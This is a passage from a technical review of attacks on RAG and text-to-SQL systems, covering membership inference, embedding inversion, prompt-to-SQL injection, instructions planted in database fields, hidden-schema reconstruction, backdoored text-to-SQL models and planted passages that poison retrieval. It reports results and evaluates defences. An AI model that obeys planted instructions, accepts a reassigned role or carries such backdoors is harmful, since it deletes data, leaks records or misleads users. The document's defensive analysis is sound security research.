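The attacker also needs a threshold score above which he concludes that the document is in the store. To find one, he runs the same procedure on similar documents that he knows are not there, and sets the threshold above nearly all of their scores. Suitable documents are easy to find if the store contains medical papers, but much harder if it contains a clinic's letters.

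### How to read the error rates

The true-positive rate is the share of documents in the store (members) that the attack correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of documents outside the store (non-members) that it wrongly reports as present. Lowering the threshold for reporting a document as present raises both rates.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 hospital letters and wants to know which of the patients also attended an addiction clinic. The clinic's store contains 20 of the letters. An attack with a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent finds 18 of them, but it also flags about 100 of the other 9,980. Only 15 per cent of its accusations are correct. A stricter threshold might find just 40 per cent of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The insurer would then have eight correct matches and about ten false ones, so 44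 per cent of the accusations would be correct. In general, if a share p of the candidates are members, the share of correct accusations is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the two rates.

Most experiments test 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. On such a set, the insurer's first attack would flag 900 members and ten non-members, so 99 per cent of its positive results would be correct. Accuracy on a balanced set is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack finds a few members among thousands of candidates. So is AUC, a common measure of the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member (0.5 is chance). The employer is in a better position than the insurer because he has only one letter to check. If he already thinks there is an even chance that the charity has it, a positive result from the same attack raises that chance to 99 per cent.

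### The attacks of 2024

The simplest design, RAG-MIA, quotes a text and asks the system whether that text appears in its context. S²MIA submits the first half of a document and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. MBA blanks out some of a document's words and counts how many the system restores.

In February 2025, Naseh and colleagues reran all three attacks on public collections of scientific and medical abstracts called NFCorpus, TREC-COVID and SCIDOCS. They used four models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Direct questioning was right 73 to 81 per cent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 52 to 55 per cent with the other three models, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, S²MIA found between 2 and 28 per cent of the members and MBA between 14 and 80 per cent. However, Lakera Guard, a commercial filter for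 malicious prompts, flagged 97 per cent of MBA's queries.

### Natural questions

Naseh and colleagues designed their attack's queries to look ordinary so that a filter would not catch them. GPT-4o writes a short description of the target document's topic and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. Each query starts with the description, which steers the search towards the document, and ends with one of the questions. GPT-4o mini works out the correct answers from the attacker's copy of the document.

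This attack identified 26 to 91 per cent of the documents that were in the store, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, depending on the collection and the model. Lakera Guard flagged 5 per cent of the attack's queries, and a GPT-4o classifier designed to recognise probing questions flagged 1.2 per cent. Preparing the questions and answers cost less than two cents per document at January 2025 prices. The insurer would pay about $170 for its 10,000 letters, but it would also have to send the clinic's chatbot 300,000 questions.

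### Exams and entailment

A system without the document can guess half the answers to yes-or-no questions correctly. The attack in *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, May 2026) makes guessing harder. It uses the model DeepSeek-R1 to turn the document into an exam of 28 questions. The exam contains true-or-false statements, gaps to fill in, and multiple-choice questions with four or five options, of which either one or two are correct. When two are correct, even a system that knows to choose two has only a one-in-six chance of guessing the right pair from four options, or one in ten from five. Filled gaps count most towards the total score and true-or-false answers least.

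The researchers tested the attack on the same three collections with four models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. It found between 82 and 99.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent.

In *Five Queries Are Enough*, also from May 2026, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues use only five questions in their method, MEntA. The questions are broad, so each answer should contain several details from different parts of the document. Software splits each answer into sentences, and a small language model judges whether the document entails any of them, meaning that the sentence must be true if the document is. An answer with at least one entailed sentence scores 1, a refusal scores −1, and the final score is the average over the five questions.

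Similarity measures can score a reply highly just because it shares the target document's topic, and testing for entailment avoids this mistake. In one test, the system replied that the excerpts did not give enough detail about certain flame retardants. The reply had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the target document, which was also about flame retardants, but the model estimated the probability of entailment at only 0.24.

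The table shows the share of members that each attack on systems using Llama 3.1 8B found at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Attack | Questions per document | NFCorpus | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 1 | 21.3% | 15.3% | 20.7% | Naseh and colleagues |
| MBA | 1 | 37.0% | 47.8% | 79.8% | Naseh and colleagues |
| Natural questions | 30 | 50.7% | 29.2% | 67.2% | Naseh and colleagues |
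| MEntA | 5 | 36.3% | 30.6% | 62.3% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| E-MIA | 28 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% | Guan and colleagues |

The three teams used different embedding models, and only Naseh and colleagues rewrote the queries in these tests, so small differences between the teams' results mean little. Results for the same attack can also vary widely. On NFCorpus with Llama 3.1 8B, Naseh and colleagues identified 16 or 21 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, depending on the embedding model. Guan and colleagues reran the attack and identified 50.5 per cent.

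Nguyen and colleagues also reran the natural-question attack with five questions instead of 30. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it found no members in 11 of 12 tests. The small number of questions explains most of this, because a system that guesses five yes-or-no answers gets them all right 3.1 per cent of the time. If more than 1 per cent of non-members reach the top score, no threshold can identify any member while keeping false positives below 1 per cent. The test shows that five yes-or-no questions are too few, but it doesn't show that MEntA is better than the attack as designed, with 30 questions.

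### Varying the length of the answer

Many model interfaces let the caller limit the length of an answer. In *BudgetLeak* (November 2025), Li, He and colleagues use this limit to test whether a store contains a particular document. They send the same question 14 times, raising the limit from 10 to 270 tokens. The answers approach the attacker's copy of the document faster if the store contains it, because each increase lets the system reproduce more of the text.

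In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker knows which language model and embedding model the target uses and has similar documents. He builds his own copy of the system and trains a classifier on its answers. The weaker version requires none of this and simply sorts the candidates into two clusters. The researchers tested both on stores of 8,000 records. These are some of the results with Llama 3 8B:

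| Store | Version | Accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues | Stronger | 98.2% | 42.9% |
| Medical dialogues | Weaker | 86.0% | 18.5% |
| Web search questions | Stronger | 95.9% | 11.5% |
| Web search questions | Weaker | 91.0% | 2.5% |
| Questions answered from Wikipedia | Stronger | 84.6% | 1.6% |
| Questions answered from Wikipedia | Weaker | 73.8% | 0.1% |

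In the last row, the attack has an accuracy of almost 74 per cent, but at the strict threshold it flags members no more often than it flags non-members. The figures in the right-hand column are also rough. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent is one document, so a single unusual document can move the threshold.

Using three length limits instead of 14 hardly changed the accuracy on web search questions (94.0 per cent), but the share of members found at the strict threshold fell from 11.5 to 1.3 per cent. An operator can block this attack by fixing the length limit, which has little effect on ordinary users. Chat windows usually don't let users set the limit anyway.

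### Defences against membership inference

Some operators already rewrite users' questions to improve the search, which disrupts attacks that depend on exact wording. On NFCorpus with Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting cut MBA's true-positive rate from 91.7 to 37.0 per cent at 1 per cent false positives. The natural-question attack stayed at about 50 per cent, because paraphrasing a question does not change its answer. However, Guan and colleagues found that rewriting cut the natural-question attack's accuracy from 98.2 to 80.1 per cent, while E-MIA lost only 0.2 points.

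Rewriting the answers can look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the natural-question attack's AUC from 0.820 to 0.490, which is no better than chance. But the rewritten answers said "affirmative" instead of "yes", which the scoring software didn't recognise, and an attacker could fix that in minutes.

Filters that inspect one question at a time also do poorly. Three filters for malicious prompts let through at least 99.7 per cent of E-MIA's queries. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a classifier based on GPT-4.1 nano caught 6 to 26 per cent of MEntA's queries and wrongly flagged 3 to 15 per cent of ordinary ones.

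Choi and colleagues look at the search results instead. Their defence, Mirabel, relies on the observation that an attack query tends to be unusually close to one document. It calculates the similarity between the query and all n documents, sets the highest value aside, and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. It then compares the highest value with this threshold:

τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ/√(2 ln n)

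The formula estimates how high the largest of n values would normally be if they followed a bell curve. The constant c is 2.97 if the operator accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of queries. For a store of 10,000 documents with a mean similarity of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.55. If the closest document has a similarity of 0.70, Mirabel removes it from the results and the system answers from the others, as if the store didn't contain it.

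Ordinary users also ask about particular documents, though. Nguyen and colleagues tried Mirabel with the recommended setting on questions that came with the three collections:

| Collection | MEntA queries flagged | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 73.8% | 59.6% |
| SCIDOCS | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 45.4% | 51.8% |

On TREC-COVID, Mirabel flagged ordinary questions more often than attacks. Each false alarm removes the passage that best matches the user's question. Nguyen and colleagues note that Mirabel raised fewer false alarms in its inventors' tests, which used general-knowledge questions. Companies usually build RAG systems to answer specific questions about their own documents, so their false-alarm rates would probably be closer to the higher ones.

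Telling the model to say "I don't know" unless the passages contain the answer doesn't help either. With such an instruction and a ban on verbatim copying, MEntA's AUC on Phi-4 14B stayed between 0.908 and 0.992. The instruction may even help an attacker, because an "I don't know" reveals that a document is missing. Adding random noise to the output, a method modelled on differential privacy, reduced MEntA's AUC to between 0.836 and 0.916, but it also damaged the answers. One sample answer about caffeine and infertility was reduced to a few disconnected words.

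Limiting the number of questions helps less here than against extraction, because five questions about one letter would not stand out. A limit would still hinder the insurer, who needs 50,000 questions even with MEntA. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that operators watch for sessions that keep retrieving the same document, but they did not test this.

Access permissions offer stronger protection where they apply. If the search skips every document the user isn't allowed to open, those documents don't affect the answers, so an attacker can't learn anything about them from what the system says. This works for a company's staff, but not for the charity's public chatbot, which uses confidential files to answer everyone.

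### Whether the scores come from the store

Research on a related question, whether a model's training data included a particular text, shows how such experiments can mislead. If the texts in the training data (members) are older than those outside it (non-members) or deal with other topics, software can tell the two groups apart without using the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) found that on most benchmarks combining text with images or other media, classifiers that never consulted the model beat the best attacks. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) warns that mismatched groups inflate both accuracy and AUC, and *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) reproduced the problem in simulations. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) makes the effect measurable by providing two sets of members, one that matches the non-members in text quality, dates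 and wording, and one that matches them only in number and length.

The RAG experiments mostly avoid this mistake. Naseh and colleagues and Guan and colleagues removed duplicates from each collection and then chose members and non-members at random, so the two groups should have similar dates and topics. Nguyen and colleagues also ran MEntA with retrieval switched off, and its AUC fell to between 0.483 and 0.524, as expected if the signal came from the store. This result doesn't rule out badly matched groups, however, because the system was instructed to say "I don't know" when it lacked sufficient context. If it declined every question, the AUC would be 0.5 no matter how the groups were matched.

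Removing duplicates also makes the experiments less realistic. Naseh and colleagues deleted texts that were nearly identical to a non-member, but real stores are full of such texts, including successive drafts of a contract and tickets written from the same template. A system that has the second draft can answer most questions about the first. Even after the clean-up, the researchers found a non-member for which the search returned the same similar document for all 30 questions. False-positive rates in a company's store could therefore be much higher than in the experiments. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants to know. An attacker who mistakes one draft of a contract for another still learns about the deal, but mistaking another patient's letter for the one being sought leads to a false accusation.

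Models can also answer some questions without retrieval. Without any documents, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 23 of 30 questions about one NFCorpus abstract that was not in the store. The abstract may have been in the model's training data, as may the public texts in the extraction experiments. Private letters should produce fewer false positives of this kind, so the experiments probably understate the danger in this respect.

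Short or generic documents are harder to identify because they contain too few distinctive details to ask about, so a two-line support ticket is safer than a long medical history. None of these experiments attacked a model released in 2026. In the MEntA tests, the largest model, Phi-4 14B, had the highest AUC on every collection, and the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, had the lowest. A model that uses retrieved passages well is more useful, but it also gives an attacker a clearer signal.

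### Recovering text from stored embeddings

An attacker who obtains the embeddings may not need to query the system. If he also has the embedding model, he can compute the embedding of a candidate document and look for a match. He can also try to recover texts he has never seen, which is called embedding inversion. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 papers, lists embedding inversion among the main threats to the retrieval stage.

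The best-known method comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. A trained model makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. The attacker embeds the guess with the same model that produced the stolen embedding and compares the two embeddings. The trained model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the cycle repeats. This recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly, as well as full names from clinical notes. Exact recovery becomes harder with the typical chunk in a RAG system, which is considerably longer, because an embedding of fixed size has to represent more words.

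That attack requires access to the embedding model and a separate inversion model trained for it. Later work relaxes both conditions. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov still query the embedding model in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), but they don't train an inversion model for it. Their method recovers the main content of a text more reliably than its exact wording. Jha, Zhang and colleagues don't need access to the original embedding model in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They learn to translate a collection of its embeddings into those of a model they know, without any pairs of matching texts. The translated embeddings reveal enough to classify the documents and infer some of their sensitive attributes, so keeping the name of the embedding model secret is poor protection.

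A user with only a chat window can't carry out any of these attacks, because the system never shows its embeddings. The likely attackers are the supplier that hosts the vector database, an employee with access to it, or a thief with a backup. Many vector databases store the chunks next to their embeddings, in which case the attacker can read the text directly. Inversion matters when a company keeps the text on its own servers and sends only the embeddings to a supplier, believing that nobody can read them.

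## Experiments on text-to-SQL interfaces

Extraction and membership inference attacks only read data. A text-to-SQL system also sends commands to a database, so an attacker who can influence those commands may be able to change or delete records. The possible damage depends on the permissions of the system's database login. Few text-to-SQL experiments restricted those permissions, so many of their results show what SQL a model will write but not whether a well-configured database would run it.

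### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. David C recounts that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins then led to better habits, and the flaw is now rare in websites. Parameterised queries fixed the problem because the programmer writes the whole statement in advance and the visitor supplies only values.

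Developers of a text-to-SQL system can't write the query in advance, because they don't know what the user will ask. The model therefore chooses the table, the columns, the conditions and the type of command. It could use placeholders for the values, but they would not stop it from reading a table it shouldn't or deleting one it is meant to query. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because the model translates a plain-language request into a working command. Tools that detect classical SQL injection don't help much, because they look for outside text that has broken out of its slot in a query template, and text-to-SQL systems have no such template.

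Developers can restore the old protection by writing a fixed set of parameterised queries and letting the model choose one and fill in the values. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) put this first in their advice to developers in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. However, users can then no longer ask questions that the developers did not foresee, and the ability to ask such questions is the main reason for using text-to-SQL.

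### Prompt-to-SQL injection

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, a 2023 preprint by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, introduced the term prompt-to-SQL injection for input that makes a model write the SQL an attacker wants. The team built a small job site with a table of users and a table of job advertisements. Its chatbot used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular framework for connecting language models to other software. One version of the chatbot could run a single query per question, and the other was an agent that could run several. The chatbot's database login could read every table and run any type of SQL statement.

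The researchers ran each attack 20 times for the 2025 paper:

| Attack | Where the attacker's text was | Success with one query | Success with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out the users table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a rule in the prompt | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | Chat | 100% | 100% |
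| Make the chatbot give a false answer | Job advertisement | 100% | 60% |
| Change another user's email address | Job advertisement | Not possible | 100% |

The first three attacks needed no trickery because LangChain's standard prompt did not forbid anything. For the next two, the researchers added rules, including one that told the model never to delete or update data. Simply telling the model to ignore this rule failed, but assigning it a new role as an assistant with full powers worked. The preprint's version of this attack also included an invented record of the same command succeeding earlier. LangChain's prompt had labelled lines for the question, query, result and answer. The attacker copied that layout, and the model continued the pattern. In 2026, Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models by imitating the style of a model's own reasoning.

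The other rule was to return only the data of the logged-in user, whose user number the application inserted into the prompt. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the user number to be both 1 and 2, which returned nothing. The attacker then claimed to be user 2, and the model dropped the restriction. The application had a record of who was logged in, but it passed this to the model as a sentence in the prompt, which the attacker could contradict with another sentence.

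In the last two attacks, the attacker placed instructions in a job advertisement, without using the chat himself, and waited for somebody to ask about jobs. One advertisement made the chatbot reply that there were no vacancies. The other made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which would let him take over the account by resetting its password. The agent then queried the advertisements again and answered the original question, leaving out the planted advertisement. The single-query version was immune to this attack because it had already used its only query when it read the advertisement.

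### Other models and real applications

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 33B, and on two weaker models that could not run the agent reliably. All the attacks worked on GPT-4 and Vicuna. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the agent changed the email address but then mentioned the attack in its answer or repeated the update endlessly. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. The team failed to reproduce the email attack on it in the preprint but had succeeded by 2025. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better prompt may succeed. All these models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably refuse at least the cruder requests.

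The team also hired two security analysts to attack locally installed copies of five open-source applications. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that were technically possible. A Mistral 7B model trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11 of the 23, so an attacker could automate part of the work.

The features that did stop attacks were in the applications' code. Dataherald refused every query that would write to the database, and Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so neither was vulnerable to the email attack. An attacker could still make both give false answers. The paper does not report which permissions the five applications' database logins had.

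The job site's results, in contrast, depend on its login's full permissions. A read-only login would have stopped four of the seven attacks, because they delete or change data. Per-user permissions would have stopped the two that read other people's records. Neither measure would have prevented the false answer about vacancies, because the chatbot was supposed to read job advertisements.

### Four layers of defence

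The team then wrote LangShield, a set of four defences for LangChain.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks it stopped | Average time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Blocks every statement except SELECT, which reads data | Deleting or changing data | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Query rewriting | Limits sensitive tables to the user's own rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading | Puts the user's own data into the prompt, so that fewer questions need a query | Reading other users' data | Not reported |
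| Guard model | Inspects the rows before the main model reads them | Both attacks through job advertisements | 0.43 seconds |

Query rewriting is the most interesting of these because it lets the model write any query it likes. In the support database, suppose customer 5 persuades the model to fetch every email address:

```sql
SELECT email FROM customers;
```

The software replaces the table with a smaller one that contains only that customer's row:

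```sql
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 5) AS own_rows;
```

The database runs the inner query first, so the outer query can read only what the inner one returns. The customer number comes from the login, and the model can't change it. This works as long as the software recognises every mention of a sensitive table and the developer has listed all such tables.

The guard model is the only layer that addresses false answers, and its effectiveness is the least certain. GPT-3.5, used as the guard, caught 55 per cent of 60 planted texts when given only the rows, 88 per cent when also given the user's question, and all 60 when also required to write out its reasoning first. On a larger set of 1,120 texts, mostly generated by a language model from the analysts' originals, it caught 99.55 per cent. But these texts were designed to fool the chatbot, not the guard, so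 the result doesn't show how well the guard would withstand an adaptive attack.

The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, all written by GPT-4. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, or 200 false alarms a day for a service that handles 10,000 questions daily. The delay from each check is tolerable in a chat, but its exact length is unclear. The paper reports an average of 0.43 seconds, but its total of 64 seconds for 60 texts works out at just over one second each.

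The preprint listed tighter database permissions as one of the four defences. The 2025 paper left them out of LangShield because an administrator has to set them in the database, outside LangChain, but it still advises developers to give the model only the privileges it needs.

*Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), the team's update for the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, published in 2026, reports the same experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers acknowledge that public reports of such attacks destroying customer databases remain rare, and suggest that this may be because companies do not disclose attacks and because the systems are new. They also warn against relying on better models' greater resistance to attack, and argue that controls outside the model remain necessary even after further training.

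### Pandora and the phishing email

An attack through stored text doesn't need to change the database if the agent has another tool. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, by Park at the security firm Trend Micro, demonstrates this with a test agent called Pandora and the sample database Chinook, which represents a business with customer records and restricted staff data. Pandora classifies the question, translates it into SQL, runs the query and summarises the result. An attacker hides instructions in a field that customers fill in, such as feedback or delivery notes. When a customer service employee later asks about that customer's purchases, the planted text reaches the model in the summarising step. The model then writes an email that looks like a security notice from the company's IT department instead of a summary, and the agent sends it to other staff. The link in the email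 shows a trustworthy address but leads to the attacker's site.

Park also accessed restricted staff records through the chat. The prompts prohibited this, but a series of invented examples pairing the attacker's name with the restricted tables led the model to treat him as authorized to see them.

All the restrictions in the demonstration were in Pandora's prompts, and Park mentions no database permissions. Such permissions would have stopped the theft of staff records if the database could identify the user behind each query. They would not have prevented the phishing email, because the employee had good reason to read the delivery notes and the damage came from the email tool. Park shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates. Wang and colleagues tested whole data agents more systematically in 2026.

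### Reconstructing a hidden schema

An attacker who wants a particular query needs to know the table and column names. These names can themselves be secret. Employees who saw only the column name `planned_dismissal_date`, for example, could infer that dismissals were planned.

The model needs the schema to write queries, so its queries can reveal it. Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, tested this on interfaces that show users the generated SQL, as many tools for analysts do. Their attack starts with no knowledge of the database:

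1. The attacker sends 50 inputs, some of them questions about the structure of the database and others random strings of characters.
2. GPT-4 reads the resulting queries, lists the tables and columns that they mention, and guesses what other tables such a database would have.
3. GPT-4 writes 30 ordinary questions aimed at the gaps, and the attacker sends them to the system. If there is a table of students, for example, it may ask which courses they take.
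4. GPT-4 combines all the output into a full schema.

The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented names:

F1 = 2 × correct names / (names guessed + names that exist)

If a database has ten tables and the attacker guesses nine names, eight of them correctly, the score is 16/19, or 0.84. The table shows average scores on the databases of Spider and BIRD, two common text-to-SQL benchmarks. A column counts as correct only if the attacker also assigns it to the right table.

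| Attacked model | Spider, tables | Spider, columns | BIRD, tables | BIRD, columns | Spider, tables, random strings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 0.994 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.497 | 0.959 |
| Llama 2 | 0.978 | 0.877 | 0.969 | 0.409 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.942 | 0.352 | 0.652 |
| Llama 3 | 0.852 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.294 | 0.536 |
| SQLCoder | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.337 | 0.705 |
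| T5-Large | 0.746 | 0.369 | 0.600 | 0.144 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 with protective prompt | 0.772 | 0.515 | 0.680 | 0.234 | 0.014 |

The low scores for columns in BIRD partly reflect the small number of questions. With 300 initial inputs instead of 50, GPT-4's score rose from 0.352 to 0.601. But the databases averaged only five to seven tables, and a company database with hundreds would take many more questions.

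The last row shows the effect of telling GPT-4 to answer "N/A" to gibberish and to questions about the schema. This almost completely stopped random strings from working but was much less effective against the full attack, which also uses ordinary questions. A correct query has to name the tables it uses, so the model can't answer ordinary questions correctly without revealing those names.

Database permissions don't solve this problem by themselves, because the model has already received the whole schema in its prompt and the attack needs only the text of the queries, even if the database refuses to run them. Klisura and Rios therefore recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that the current user may see. Hiding the SQL would also make the attack harder, but analysts often need to see it to check the answer.

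### Backdoors in downloaded models

A company that downloads a ready-made text-to-SQL model has to trust whoever trained it. In a backdoor attack, the trainer teaches the model to behave normally except when a question contains a certain signal, called a trigger. *TrojanSQL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early backdoor attack on text-to-SQL, which usually required poisoning half of the training data. *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ToxicSQL, an attack that needs far less poisoned data.

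Text-to-SQL models learn from pairs of questions and correct queries. The attacker takes a public set of these pairs, copies a few, adds a trigger to the question in each copy and replaces the query with a harmful one. The researchers used inconspicuous triggers, such as a second question mark at the end. Of the four types of harmful query, two return every row by disabling the condition that should limit the result, one makes the database pause for a long time, and one adds a second command that deletes a table.

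The attacker then trains the model on the original pairs and the altered copies together. If q is a question, s its correct query and s* the harmful version, the model learns

f(q) = s and f(q + trigger) = s*

and the attacker uploads it to a public platform. He could also slip the altered pairs into a dataset that other people use for training.

The experiments used the Spider training set of 7,000 pairs and three small models, T5-Small, T5-Base and Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. Altering about 31 pairs (0.44 per cent) gave an attack success rate of 79.41 per cent. The highest success rate in any test was 85.81 per cent. The backdoor also worked on databases not used in training.

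A company would normally test a downloaded model by its execution accuracy, the share of test questions for which its query returns the same result as the correct query. This test doesn't reveal the backdoor, however many ordinary questions it includes, because those questions don't contain the trigger. Lin and colleagues found that none of the questions in their data contained their punctuation triggers. The model still scored well on ordinary questions because it had also learned from all the original pairs.

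An attacker who can use the finished system can type the trigger himself. Otherwise he has to wait for a user to type it by accident. That could delete a table but wouldn't send him any data.

The researchers' description of the threat doesn't include limits on the database login. With a read-only login, the deletion would fail. The queries meant to return every row would still run, but they would return only the rows the login may read, so permissions tied to each user would contain most of the harm. Stopping the long pause would require a separate time limit.

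### Classifiers for questions and queries

Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025), in *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems*, tried to filter out attacks with two small classifiers. They trained the classifiers on SQLShield, a dataset they built from existing text-to-SQL benchmarks. It contains about 5,400 malicious and 5,100 harmless questions, each with its SQL query. In 3,000 of the malicious questions, a fragment of SQL replaces a value such as a city name. The rest are commands written directly in SQL, plain requests for harmful operations, and attempts to get around rules in the prompt.

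One classifier checks the user's question before it reaches the text-to-SQL model, and the other checks the finished query before the database runs it. An agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo coordinates the steps. The classifiers were right on 99.7 and 99.8 per cent of examples not used in training, and each check took about 11 milliseconds.

The paper reports a 70 per cent improvement in security "compared to solely relying on a text-to-SQL model". It doesn't show the calculation, but the figure matches a test with 200 malicious questions from SQLShield. GPT-3.5 with no defence wrote harmful queries for 139 of them (69.5 per cent). With the classifiers in place, none of the 200 reached the text-to-SQL model. GPT-4 wrote 117 harmful queries, so the same filter would have improved security by only 58.5 per cent against that baseline.

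The perfect score is also weak evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks, because the 200 questions came from the same templates as the training examples. Chafik and colleagues tested one such attack by backdooring a small code model, StarCoderBase 1B, so that it wrote harmful queries when a question contained a trigger word. The question classifier caught only 16 of 300 such questions, since they looked harmless. When tested separately, the query classifier flagged all 300 resulting queries, but the complete system rejected only 290. The paper doesn't explain why the system missed the other ten, but the coordinating agent, itself a language model, may not always have acted on the classifier's verdict.

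Neither classifier inspects the rows the database returns, so this design would not stop a planted job advertisement from making the chatbot deny there are vacancies. The query classifier also has no information about who requested a query. The same SQL query for all customers' email addresses is routine when the accounts department requests it but causes a breach if a customer receives the results.

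Chafik and colleagues counted harmful queries but did not test whether a database with restricted permissions would have run them. They argue that strict database rules can hinder people who need complex queries. That is a fair objection to rules that hide useful columns from analysts, but a read-only login would block every deletion in the dataset without restricting people who only ask questions.

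## Experiments with planted data in document stores and databases

An attacker who can add text to a data source can plant false content and wait for someone else to ask a question that retrieves it, as Pedro and colleagues showed with a planted job advertisement. Poisoning is the most popular subject in research on RAG security and makes up 28.4 per cent of the literature that Mu and colleagues counted. Most poisoning experiments plant false facts rather than commands.

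### How a planted passage changes an answer

Suppose the support company gives customers 30 days to ask for a refund, and a competitor wants the company's assistant to tell them they have seven. A planted help article works only if the search returns it when a customer asks about refunds and the model then bases its answer on it. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the customer's question would match the question perfectly but contain no answer, and a convincing false article might match the question less closely than the real article does.

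Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, met both conditions by joining two pieces of text:

planted passage = copy of the question + false statement

The attacker can't see the document store or use the system's language model, and in the simpler version doesn't know the embedding model either. GPT-4 writes a false statement of about 30 words, and the attacker tests it by asking GPT-4 the question with that statement as its only source. If GPT-4 doesn't give the wrong answer, it writes another statement. Getting a statement that worked took between one and three attempts on average.

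The researchers used two stores of Wikipedia passages (2.7 million and 5.2 million) and one of 8.8 million passages from the web. They chose 100 factual questions for each store and planted five passages per question. Across eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to between 88 and 99 per cent of the questions. GPT-4's rates for the three stores, in that order, were 97, 93 and 92 per cent. The scoring software counted any reply containing the false answer, which slightly overstated the result. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies for the smallest store, they counted 92 per cent instead of 97.

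They also planted each part of the passage alone. These are the results for PaLM 2 on the smallest store, where the search returned five passages per question:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| False statement | 48% | 69% |
| Command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Copy of the question and false statement | 96% | 97% |

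The last row also shows how much the test favoured the attacker. Five passages were planted and the search returned five, so the model usually read only planted text, and nothing in it contradicted the false claim. When the search returned more than five passages, some were genuine and the attack succeeded less often. The success rate was also lower against an agent that could search several times before answering, at 72, 58 and 52 per cent on the three stores.

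Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Removing duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success rate with PaLM 2 on the smallest store from 97 to 87 per cent. A filter for unnatural language also failed because the planted passages were in fluent English.

### One planted passage against several correct ones

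*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one passage per question. The passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by the latest data, so that it outweighs the genuine passages. One version fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template as natural prose. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, cites success rates of 97 and 95 per cent for the two versions in the original tests.

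These rates depend on how much correct information the store contains. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five common collections, then added more passages with the correct answers and ran the attacks again. The table shows success rates on two of the collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The last attack in the table plants a command that makes the system refuse to answer.

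| Attack | Natural Questions | With more correct passages | HotpotQA | With more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |
| Command to refuse | 85% | 3% | 100% | 0% |

The attacks failed for different reasons. On Natural Questions, the retrieval score (F1) of CorruptRAG's template fell from 0.86 to 0.07, so the search rarely returned it. PoisonedRAG's score fell less, from 0.96 to 0.48. The search still found many of its passages, but the model mostly relied on the correct ones.

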